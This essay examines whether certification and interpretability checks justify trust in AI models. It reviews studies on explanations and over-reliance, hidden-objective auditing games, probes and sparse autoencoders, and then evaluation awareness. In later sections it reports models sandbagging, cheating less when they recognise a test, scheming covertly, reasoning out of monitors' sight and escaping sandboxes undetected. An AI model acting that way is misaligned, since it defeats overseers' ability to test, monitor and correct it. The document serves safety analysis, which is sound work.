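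Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the plane was "compliant and not safe", Good Morning America reported.

The certificate probably didn't make people fly much more. Without the MAX, airlines would mostly have used older 737s or Airbus planes, so the harm came from replacing those planes with a more dangerous one. Something closer to risk compensation may have happened when Boeing designed the MAX. The plane's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing developed MCAS, a system meant to make it easier to control. MCAS therefore helped Boeing fit those engines to a 50-year-old design.

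### Why flying became safer anyway

Commercial aviation as a whole has a far better record. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra's *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) estimates that a passenger's chance of dying each time they board a plane fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 7.9 million in 2008–2017, and to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, even though the last period includes both MAX crashes. According to the World Bank, passenger numbers rose from about 310 million in 1970 to about 4.5 billion in 2019.

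The risk per boarding fell about 39-fold while traffic grew about 14-fold, so expected deaths per year fell by nearly two thirds. Even if greater safety had caused all the growth in traffic, the offset fraction would be only about a third. The true figure must be lower, because people also flew more as they got richer and tickets got cheaper. This matches the later stage of Trammell's aircraft example, in which flying is already widespread and further safety improvements mostly save lives.

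Certification is only part of the reason flying became safer, since engines, navigation and pilot training also improved. But aviation authorities had ways to correct a bad certificate, and these were weak or missing in the other cases.

One was independence. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but doesn't certify aircraft, so its investigators aren't judging their own work. Regulators in other countries can also act on their own, and China, the EU and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did. By contrast, US law barred the financial regulator from examining the substance of the rating agencies' models, even though other rules required institutions to rely on the ratings.

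Changing who pays a certifier would not be enough to make it reliable. BBBOnLine charged the sites it checked almost as much as TRUSTe did, yet seems to have checked them better. QinetiQ was supposed to be independent of BAE Systems but still approved reports it hadn't read.

Aviation also gets clear feedback from its failures. A plane crash is hard to hide, and Indonesian investigators published their final report on the first MAX crash within a year. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, so they have a strong reason to report problems. Mortgage losses, by contrast, took years to appear, then came almost all at once. The RAF had a warning in 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, but it failed to learn enough from it.

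AI failures will often be harder to recognise than a plane crash. If a sepsis model misses a patient who then dies, the hospital may blame the illness and never check the model's score. Certifiers would also need feedback on their own mistakes. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the Senate panel suggested ranking credit raters by the accuracy of their ratings. Buyers could similarly judge AI inspectors by how often serious faults turn up in models that passed.

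Aviation authorities can withdraw their approval and have often done so. They grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months, according to NBC San Diego. The FAA also revoked the certificate of the company that had rebuilt the faulty sensor in the first crash, and the EU had banned the airline involved, Lion Air, from 2007 to 2016. But this power only helps if authorities use it in time. The MAX kept flying for more than four months after the first crash, until a second one killed another 157 people.

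The rating agencies could withdraw their approval too, and eventually did so thousands of times. By then, so many institutions held the securities that the downgrades helped bring down the market. AI developers could face the same problem. They can switch off a model that runs on their own servers, but not one that customers have downloaded. Even when they can switch a model off, doing so could harm patients if hospitals have already cut the staff who used to do its work.

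## Do explanations make people trust a model more than they should?

Investors who bought triple-A mortgage securities had to trust the rating agencies. An explanation of an AI model should be safer to rely on than a rating, because people can use it to judge the model for themselves. For about ten years, researchers have tested how well people do this by showing them a model, usually with an explanation, and recording whether they approve it, follow its advice or correct its mistakes.

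Higher trust isn't always a mistake. Suppose a hospital group is considering 100 models, of which 80 are sound and 20 are faulty. Without explanations, it approves 60% of each kind, so it deploys 48 sound models and 12 faulty ones. Explanations might leave these numbers unchanged. If they raise approval to 75% for every model, the group deploys 60 sound models and 15 faulty ones. If they help staff tell the models apart, approval might rise to 75% for the sound ones and fall to 45% for the faulty ones, so the group deploys 60 sound models and 9 faulty ones.

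Experiments have found all of these outcomes. Researchers have to include faulty models or wrong advice to tell them apart. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice, so it couldn't have detected over-reliance (following a model when it is wrong).

### Would people approve the model?

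Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied a situation close to a real release decision in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They asked 197 data scientists to examine a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had deliberately damaged the data, for instance by changing the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the model predicted suspiciously high incomes at that age.

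Every participant saw charts of how the model used its inputs, made either with SHAP or with a simpler kind of model whose workings can be drawn directly. For about half of them, the researchers had rearranged the labels so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These scrambled charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but had no detectable effect on how ready people thought it was for deployment. Overall, about two thirds of participants rated its readiness above the midpoint of the scale, and 18% rated it below. At most 6% could accurately say what the scores on any type of chart meant.

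In a smaller session, 11 data scientists explored the same model themselves and each found, on average, 2.5 of the six problems built into the exercise. One noticed the jump in income at age 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Everyone in the survey saw charts, so the survey can't show that charts increased approval. The model was about 90% accurate, and some participants said they would deploy it because of its performance figures. The survey does show that a nonsensical explanation did little to stop them.

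As with the insurance charts, a vendor could tailor an explanation to win approval, in this case by leaving out factors the model uses. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students what information a model should use to predict whether a defendant is too risky to release on bail. They then built a model that used race and gender, which the students most objected to, and ignored past jail terms and missed court dates, which the students most wanted it to use. To explain the model, they produced a simplified set of rules that mentioned the jail terms and court dates but not race or gender. These rules still matched the model's predictions 98% of the time, because other facts about a person can stand in for race and gender.

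Forty-one of the students saw either the real model or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Only 9% of those who saw the real model said yes, compared with 88% of those who saw the misleading rules. Each group had only about ten people, but chance is very unlikely to produce such a large gap. Only 10% said yes after seeing another explanation, which did mention race and gender. So the students reacted sensibly to what they read, but those who saw the misleading rules couldn't take into account what the rules left out.

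Six other students could ask the explanation software their own questions, such as how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that approvers should choose the questions themselves rather than rely on an explanation the vendor picked.

Neither study had a group that judged the model without any explanation, but *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) did. Its 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One version of the classifier was sound, and the other relied on an irrelevant feature of the picture, as a medical model might rely on a hospital's tag on an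 X-ray.

Among people who had no warning about such faults, the median rating without explanations was 4 for both versions. Each of the three kinds of explanation lowered the faulty version's rating to 3. Two of them left the sound version at 4, so they helped people tell the versions apart, but the third lowered the sound version to 3 as well. When the researchers warned people about possible faults, the faulty version's rating fell to 2 with one method, TCAV, which tests whether a concept chosen by the user affects the model's output.

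Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations were ineffective, since a median rating of 3 is not a rejection. That is a fair verdict on explanations as a way to find faults, but the result is more encouraging about over-trust, because none of the explanations made people keener to deploy the faulty model. A rating of 3 would stop a harmful release at a company that requires reviewers to be enthusiastic, but not at one that requires only that they have no clear objection.

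But people who doubt a model don't always reject it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. When a model relied on the photo's background, most participants noticed that the explanation highlighted the wrong part, but some still recommended selling the model. Participants more firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

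The clearest case of an explanation lowering trust is in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photos in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it learned to look for snow. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and 10 of the students trusted the classifier. After the students saw LIME's highlights of the parts of each picture behind the predictions, only 3 did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

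Some students might have become more doubtful just because the researchers asked them the same question twice, and the experiment didn't check whether LIME would also lower trust in a sound classifier. A second experiment partly fills this gap. It asked people without machine learning expertise to choose between two classifiers that sorted texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. The first scored 94% on the standard test but only 57% on new websites, because it relied on details such as authors' names. The second scored 89% on the test and 69% on the websites. Most people who saw explanations chose the second classifier, although comparing only the test scores would have led them to choose the worse one.

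Explanations seem to help most when they show the fault and the reader already knows it is one. If an explanation shows that a model uses snow to tell wolves from dogs, anyone can see the mistake. In the bail experiment, the explanation didn't show the fault, and in the census survey the fault appeared as a strange bump that a reader could explain away. A doctor might see at once why antibiotics are a problem as an input to the sepsis model, while a hospital manager might think it sensible for the model to use information about a patient's medicines.

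### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

After an organisation approves a model, its staff still have to decide when to follow the model's recommendations. If explanations help them catch the model's mistakes, wider use is less dangerous.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran experiments with 3,800 people using models that predicted house prices. The models gave the same predictions, but only some participants could see how they worked. People who saw a simple, transparent model were better at anticipating its predictions, but no better at following it when it was right. Transparency also made people worse at noticing when the model was badly wrong. The researchers suspect information overload, since someone busy reading a formula may not notice that the price is absurd.

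In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published in the medical journal JAMA a similar test with 457 hospital clinicians. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The table shows how accurate they were.

| Help from AI | Without explanations | With explanations |
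|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Deliberately biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model made clinicians much less accurate, and explanations recovered only about 2 percentage points of accuracy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations gave clinicians a good opportunity to spot the problem because, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Healthcare Dive reports that the researchers thought limited knowledge of AI might be one reason clinicians missed the bias.

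The explanations didn't make clinicians trust the biased model more. But regulatory guidance had recommended explanations to reduce the harm from a model's errors. If a hospital uses a model more widely because it expects explanations to help doctors catch errors, it is relying on a protection that this trial didn't find. This false assurance can increase exposure to the model's errors even if no doctor's opinion of the model changes.

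Explanations also added little in an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of such studies, reports that the surgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the model's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap of what had influenced it. The second increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (16%) as having a low risk of bias, so counting papers overstates the strength of the evidence in medicine.

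Vasconcelos and colleagues are more optimistic in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which summarises the controlled studies, says that the value of an explanation depends on how much work it takes to use. For example, a route drawn on a map is quick to check, but a list of forty weighted inputs may take longer to check than the patient's notes. The paper adds that making people think before they accept advice may reduce over-reliance, but requires more effort from them. A hospital that bought a model to save staff time may not want its doctors to spend that time on checking.

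People's stated trust in a model is also a poor guide to how much they rely on it. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that people said they trusted a 97% accurate classifier less when it came with an explanation, yet they accepted its predictions more often when the explanation was faithful. No explanation fooled people into trusting a classifier that was right only 3% of the time. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that shows the evidence for each claim in a language model's answers about research papers. Its 26 users said they trusted the model less, but there was no significant change in how much they relied on it. A survey in which hospital staff say they have become more sceptical of a model would therefore be weak evidence that they check it more.

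### What happens when a language model shows its reasoning?

Most of the earlier experiments used models that sort pictures or score rows of a table. Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, and many write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This text may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases. In more than half of them, a misleading hint influenced the model and appeared in its reasoning, but not in the answer shown to the user.

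In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several ways of presenting a model's answers. They gave high school graduates eight questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam and the model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a small bonus each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

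| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about as many wrong ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about 4 points, while seeing arguments on both sides lowered it by 7. Both changes could easily be due to chance, because each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. The figures therefore give weaker support than Palod and colleagues suggest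 for their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right.

The findings about the feeling of understanding are more worrying. Participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, although a different model had written it afterwards. They said the same of the AI's actual reasoning 57% of the time. People accepted 87% of the answers when they found the reasoning helpful and 36% when they didn't, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56% versus 67%). Some may have called the reasoning helpful because they already believed the answer, so the feeling may not have caused the errors. Even so, an approver's claim to understand how a model works is weak evidence that the model is right.

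People can also miss faults in a model's reasoning. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one example each of a model's moral judgement about a picture and a short text, along with its chain of reasoning. The researchers had put a fault into most of these chains. Participants reported an error in 69% of the chains with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with an important step missing. They also reported errors in 16% of the chains that had none, so some of the 39% were probably lucky guesses.

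Missing steps were also the most common fault in the unaltered model reasoning that Park and colleagues examined. As in the bail experiment, people were much better at judging the information they were shown than at noticing that something was missing. Confident wording cut the odds that someone would report an error by about 40%, while their stated trust stayed the same.

Participants did trust better reasoning somewhat more. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 3.2 for sound reasoning, 2.9 when a step was missing, and 2.2 to 2.3 when the reasoning contained invented details or contradictions. But every participant saw some reasoning, so the study can't show whether reasoning raises trust compared with a bare answer. People may also judge moral questions, which often have no agreed answer, differently from a diagnosis or a loan decision.

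Sources may be more useful than explanations. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources made them rely less on wrong ones. A source gives readers something to check outside the model, but it only helps if they open it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that citations can increase trust even when they barely support the claim.

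Some recent results are positive. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers assessed trustworthiness in 12 questions. With explanations from a language model, their accuracy rose by 29% and their confidence by 25%. Good explanations should have this effect, but the group was small and we can learn little from the result about what happens when the model is wrong.

### From one person's judgement to an organisation's decision

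These experiments measure a rating, a yes-or-no answer or a single decision, but none measures how widely people would deploy the model. A data scientist can rate a model 5 out of 7 for readiness without saying whether it should run in three hospital wards or three hundred, and that number could affect total harm more than the approval itself.

An explanation's effect on an organisation will also depend on who reads it. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people with more machine learning experience gave the model lower deployment ratings, while people who found the explanations reasonable gave it higher ones. The same charts could therefore lead senior engineers to block a release at one company and reassure the sales department that makes the decision at another. But Kaur (2024) cites several studies in which machine learning practitioners, as well as ordinary users, misused interpretability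 tools and trusted them too much.

People in an organisation also have to persuade each other. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) studied how data scientists and colleagues in other roles negotiate over interpretability at work. An experiment on one person at a screen leaves out this negotiation, though Kaur and colleagues did ask participants how they would convince a customer that the model was ready. Some relied on the charts and on stories they had made up to fit them. The customer might never learn that the person recommending the model hadn't understood the charts.

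But unlike the participants, companies can spend weeks on a decision, run a small pilot, hire specialists to look for faults and ask several people to review an explanation. If each of three reviewers has a 39% chance of noticing a missing step, as in Park and colleagues' study, and they work independently, the chance that at least one notices is 77%. If all three read the same summary and trust the same colleague, that chance may be little better than 39%. More reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each reviewer objects to 16% of sound explanations, at least one of three independent reviewers would object to about 40% of them, and a company in a hurry might learn to ignore the objections.

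## How much should a clean interpretability check lower our estimate of risk?

Suppose that one in ten new models has a dangerous hidden trait, such as a tendency to deceive people when nobody is likely to notice. An interpretability check flags 80% of models with the trait (its sensitivity) and mistakenly flags 5% of models without it. If a developer runs the check on a new model and gets a clean result, what is the chance that the model has the trait?

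Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have the trait, and the check flags 80 of them and misses 20. It also flags 45 of the 900 sound models and passes the other 855. So 875 models get a clean result, and 20 of those (about 2.3%) have the trait. A clean result therefore lowers the estimated risk by more than three quarters, but a developer whose limit is 1% should still not release the model.

Suppose the developer wrongly believes that the check has a sensitivity of 99%. It will assume that only one of the 100 faulty models gets through, and estimate the risk at 1 in 856, or 0.12%. That estimate is about twenty times too low, but because it is below the 1% limit, the model will pass.

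The calculation is easier to repeat with odds, meaning the chance that a model has the trait divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds after a clean result = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false alarm rate)

In the example, the odds before the check are 1 to 9, and the clean result multiplies them by 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. The table shows the risk that remains after a clean result, assuming a 5% false alarm rate throughout.

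| Sensitivity | Risk was 1% | Risk was 10% | Risk was 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84% | 8.6% | 27% |
| 50% | 0.53% | 5.5% | 18% |
| 80% | 0.21% | 2.3% | 8.3% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 0.58% | 2.2% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.12% | 0.45% |

To bring a 10% risk below 1%, the check needs a sensitivity of more than 91%. The false alarm rate matters much less. At a sensitivity of 80%, a clean result would leave a risk of 2.7% if the check wrongly flagged 20% of sound models, and 2.3% if it wrongly flagged 5%.

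A developer that is unsure of the check's sensitivity should use its average estimate. Suppose it thinks the check is equally likely to catch 99% or 60% of faulty models. The average is 79.5%, so the remaining risk is again about 2.3%. The even chance of 99% sensitivity helps very little, because nearly all the missed faults come from the case where sensitivity is 60%.

The mistake does the most damage when it affects how widely the developer uses the model. If expected harm is proportional to both the chance of the trait and the amount of use, a fall in that chance from 10% to 2.3% would let the developer use the model 4.4 times as much without increasing expected harm. A developer that believes the chance is 0.12% will think it can use the model 86 times as much. If it does, expected harm will be about twenty times what it would have been without the check.

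### Looking for planted faults

To measure sensitivity, researchers need models they know to be faulty, so they usually make their own. In a blind audit, also called an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden trait and another tries to find the trait without knowing what it is.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then gave it to four teams. Three teams found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could prompt the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not. The successful teams also searched the training data and tested the model's behaviour, so their success wasn't due to interpretability alone.

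Three of the four teams found the fault, a success rate of 75%, but with so few teams the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 99%. If a team found nothing in a model with a 10% risk, the remaining risk would be about 8% at the low end of that range and about 0.1% at the high end. All four teams also examined the same model, so the result mostly shows how hard that one fault was to find.

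Auditors did worse in a 2025 auditing game that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran to evaluate ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability. They could not reliably tell which models were sandbagging.

The developer in the example would need much larger exercises to justify its confidence. To show with 95% confidence that a check catches at least 99% of faults, researchers would have to try it on 299 independent faults and miss none. Showing that it catches at least 91%, the rate needed to meet the 1% limit, would still take 34 faults without a miss.

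A check that passes such a test may still miss faults that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Would this change your answer?* why planted faults may be easier to find. Researchers usually plant a trait by briefly training the model further on one narrow subject, which tends to leave something out of place in its internal activity. For example, if a model has been trained to keep a word secret, an auditor can read which concepts are active just as the model begins its reply and pick out one that nobody in the conversation has mentioned.

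A naturally occurring fault may leave no such clue. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a model called Gemma misread a short piece of code in which two numbers were named "max" and "min" but weren't used as a maximum and a minimum. Gemma misstated the result in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed the numbers "a" and "b". The misleading names were in the prompt, so an auditor looking for an out-of-place concept would have found nothing.

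Planted faults could also be harder to find than natural ones, since the people planting them may try to hide them, while faults from ordinary training can be obvious when the model is used. According to work that Karvonen and colleagues cite, how easily auditors find a planted fault depends on how the researchers trained the model. The success rate on one set of planted faults therefore doesn't reliably predict even the rate on another set.

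### Probes, sparse autoencoders and newer tools

A probe is a simple formula for detecting one thing in a model's internal activity. Researchers record the activity while the model processes, say, honest and deceptive statements, label each recording, and fit the formula that best separates the two groups. They can then apply it to new activity with very little computation.

In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported a probe that caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses when set to flag 1% of ordinary conversation. But the probe was tested on single responses in scenarios that researchers already knew to be deceptive. A model that deceives people only in rare situations may give thousands of honest responses during an inspection, and even a perfect probe would find no deception in them. Nanda accepts that probes might do very well on a familiar model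 in a well-studied area, but would be shocked if they gave more than 99% confidence in unfamiliar situations on a new generation of models.

A probe can find only what researchers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is meant to avoid this limitation. It is a second network trained to rewrite the model's internal activity as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at any time. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. One feature might respond to the Golden Gate Bridge and another to flattery. In principle, an auditor could read through the labels and notice something nobody expected.

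But the rewriting loses information. In a later review of *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie notes that sparse autoencoders reproduced only about 65% of the variation in a model's activity, and that a model rebuilt from that would perform very poorly. A feature's meaning can also be ambiguous. A model may have a feature for flattery because it detects flattery in the text it reads, whether or not it flatters anyone. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains a certain trigger, Segerie expects a sparse autoencoder trained on text without the trigger to show no sign of the problem.

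Two newer tools describe a model's internal activity in ordinary language. An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about another model's activity, such as "What is it planning to say?" A natural-language autoencoder writes a free-form description of the activity at a chosen point in the text. Both are much easier to use than a list of thousands of features.

Karvonen and colleagues tested these two tools and sparse autoencoders on behaviour that nobody had planted. They searched ordinary conversations for odd responses, like Gemma's coding error, and changed the prompts to see what had caused them. Then they gave another AI system a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked how likely the change was to alter the behaviour. In some trials this system saw only the conversation, and in others it could also consult one of the tools up to five times.

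None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same for two inspected models and for predictors from three companies, and it held after an AI agent spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools. It is more convincing because the team included people who helped develop the activation oracle and the natural-language autoencoder, and because all three tools had helped auditors find planted faults.

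The tools sometimes revealed useful information and sometimes misled the predictor, and the two effects cancelled out. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the odd behaviour, but almost never connected them. When a change to the prompt did alter the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly identified the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

This experiment tested whether the tools help to explain behaviour that somebody has already noticed, so we can't use it to estimate their sensitivity. Karvonen and colleagues also didn't let the predictor intervene on the model's internals, for instance by suppressing a pattern to see what changes, because that would have come close to giving it the answer. Methods that do intervene might have done better. The researchers chose these questions because the answers are known, and in practice nobody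 would need a tool to answer them, since changing the prompts costs only a dollar or two. But developers most want interpretability for questions they can't answer any other way, and they have little reason to trust a tool on those questions if it fails on ones they can check.

Interpretability has a better record of controlling models than of detecting problems in them. Segerie mentions a company, Sieve, that used sparse autoencoders to stop a model from ignoring instructions in very long prompts, and reported that this worked better than other techniques. Engineers can tell whether such a fix has worked by looking at the model's output, but nobody can confirm a clean interpretability check that way.

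### When models suspect a test

Interest in internal evidence is growing despite these results, largely because the alternatives are getting weaker. Developers mostly judge a model by how it behaves in tests, which works only if it behaves the same way elsewhere. Many models now produce reasoning about whether they are being tested, a tendency researchers call evaluation awareness.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports the highest figure so far. In 96% of cases in a pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Earlier that year, Souly, Kirk and colleagues placed models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and found that two Claude models could tell these tests from real use (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026).

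A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently, but if it does, the test can become much less sensitive. Suppose a behavioural test catches 80% of faulty models that mistake it for real use, but half of all faulty models recognise the test and behave well. Its sensitivity falls to 40%, and a clean result lowers a 10% risk only to 6.6%.

A small experiment suggests that some models behave differently when they are told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that it could cheat on, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the model cheated in 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53%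 with it. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. If they hold more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised as a test could understate its cheating about fivefold.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make a safety technique look more effective than it is. *AI safety research highlights of 2025*, by the US advocacy group ARI, describes training that cut signs of covert scheming in two OpenAI models roughly 30-fold. Some of that reduction may have come from the models noticing the test. If so, the training could have partly taught them to behave well when observed, which would help their users much less.

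Reading a model's written reasoning is another way to check on it, but this is becoming less informative too, because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's work, reports that without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

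AISI also tested monitors that see only a model's actions by telling models to try to escape a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. AISI had also switched off the model's usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening, some faster than expected.

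Interpretability might fill the gap, because a thought that a model leaves out of its written reasoning could still appear in its internal activity. Anthropic already uses it this way. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company had an AI investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of its behavioural tests. A second model then scored how strongly the internal evidence linked the inspected model's behaviour to awareness of being tested. The score reached the threshold for such a link in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models.

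This figure and AISI's 96% measure different things, since AISI counted every case in which the model considered that it might be in a test. But cheema points out that even the lower figure doesn't show how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed. The model might have behaved better because it suspected a test, or it might only have added a remark about one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published three months earlier, listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

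The 43% also depends on tools of unknown accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues think one of the hardest questions to check is whether unspoken awareness of a test caused a particular action, because no simple change to the prompt would settle it. Their tools did poorly at linking causes to behaviour even where the answer was known. So people most want interpretability for a question where its errors would be very hard to notice.

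An inspection during a test is also limited to the activity that the test produces. If a model would misbehave only in real use, the activity behind the misbehaviour may never occur during the test. Developers can reduce this problem by also inspecting activity from real use, but by then they have already released the model.

### False security and the case for using the tools anyway

Segerie argued in 2023 that interpretability can give people a false sense of control. The later review gives an example from outside the laboratory. Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders led to a widely shared claim that researchers would soon solve interpretability and make models safe. At least one policy memo then seems to have dismissed safety advocates as silly, on the grounds that researchers had already solved interpretability. If policymakers believed the memo, they would have seen less need for other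 precautions, even though the research came nowhere near certifying a model as safe.

In the same review, Segerie withdrew or softened several other claims from the essay. One was that interpretability research could be too dangerous to publish because it would help companies build more powerful models, which Segerie now thinks was basically wrong. Another was that using interpretability to audit models for deception was out of reach. Segerie now calls that a little too strong, having been surprised by how well sparse autoencoders worked and how well simple probes detected models with planted triggers. But Segerie still holds to the warning about false control, with 70 to 90% confidence, and could not name a case outside toy problems where mechanistic interpretability did a practical job better than older techniques.

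Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, strongly disagreed with the original essay. Ngo thinks it is a mistake to judge a young science by the uses people can already foresee, because nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding what it was. Ngo sees interpretability as the best available route to a principled understanding of neural networks, which would let engineers make them safe by design. Ngo also rejects arguments for holding back useful work on the grounds that it might encourage other people to behave badly. Ngo says such arguments can be right in theory, but in practice they often lead people to reject good options because they aren't perfect.

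This is a good reply to anyone who wants researchers to stop, but a weaker one to the worry about clean results, because a government can fund interpretability generously and still refuse to treat a clean result as proof of safety. Electricity also had many uses before anyone understood it well, and some early wiring caused house fires.

Guest and colleagues use the term "false sense of security" for the problem Segerie calls false control, and the ways they think it can arise correspond to different mistakes in the calculation. In one of their examples, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so human judges thought the hand was holding the object. A check that can be fooled like this has a lower sensitivity than its users think.

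If a method stops working on more capable models, a sensitivity figure measured on an older model will be too high for the next model. Guest and colleagues also warn about safety-washing, in which a developer does work mainly to look safe. A customer may get the sensitivity figure from the company that gains most from exaggerating it. A developer may also fix one danger while everyone assumes it has fixed the rest. If a model has an independent 10% chance of each of two hidden traits, and the check covers only one, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has at least one from 19% to 12%.

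Guest and colleagues recommend that outside auditors assess high-risk systems, and that researchers state which dangers a method addresses and whether they expect it to keep working on more capable models. They also suggest that independent experts, perhaps commissioned by governments, publish their own assessments of developers' safety claims. A hospital board can't measure a check's sensitivity itself, but it could ask whether anyone other than the vendor has, and on what kinds of fault.

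Sensitivity also depends on what a developer does when a check finds something. In the opening example, the check flagged 80 faulty models and 45 sound ones. Suppose the developer retrains all 125 until they pass, and this removes the trait from half of the faulty models but only makes it undetectable by the check in the other half. Forty faulty models then join the 20 the check had already missed. All 1,000 models now pass, and 6% of them have the trait. If the developer had scrapped every flagged model instead, 2.3% of the remaining models would have it. A clean result after retraining therefore deserves less weight than one on the first attempt, unless the developer confirms the repair with a method it didn't use to guide the retraining.

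Nanda's position is compatible with both Segerie's caution and Ngo's enthusiasm. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and others have argued that interpretability offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Nanda responds that they see the flaws in behavioural tests clearly but don't hold interpretability to the same standard. Nanda doubts that either approach will be highly reliable for systems much smarter than people, where "highly reliable" means something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. One proposed solution is to run only the part of a network that researchers understand. With current tools, though, the supposedly understood part could still carry information that nobody has noticed.

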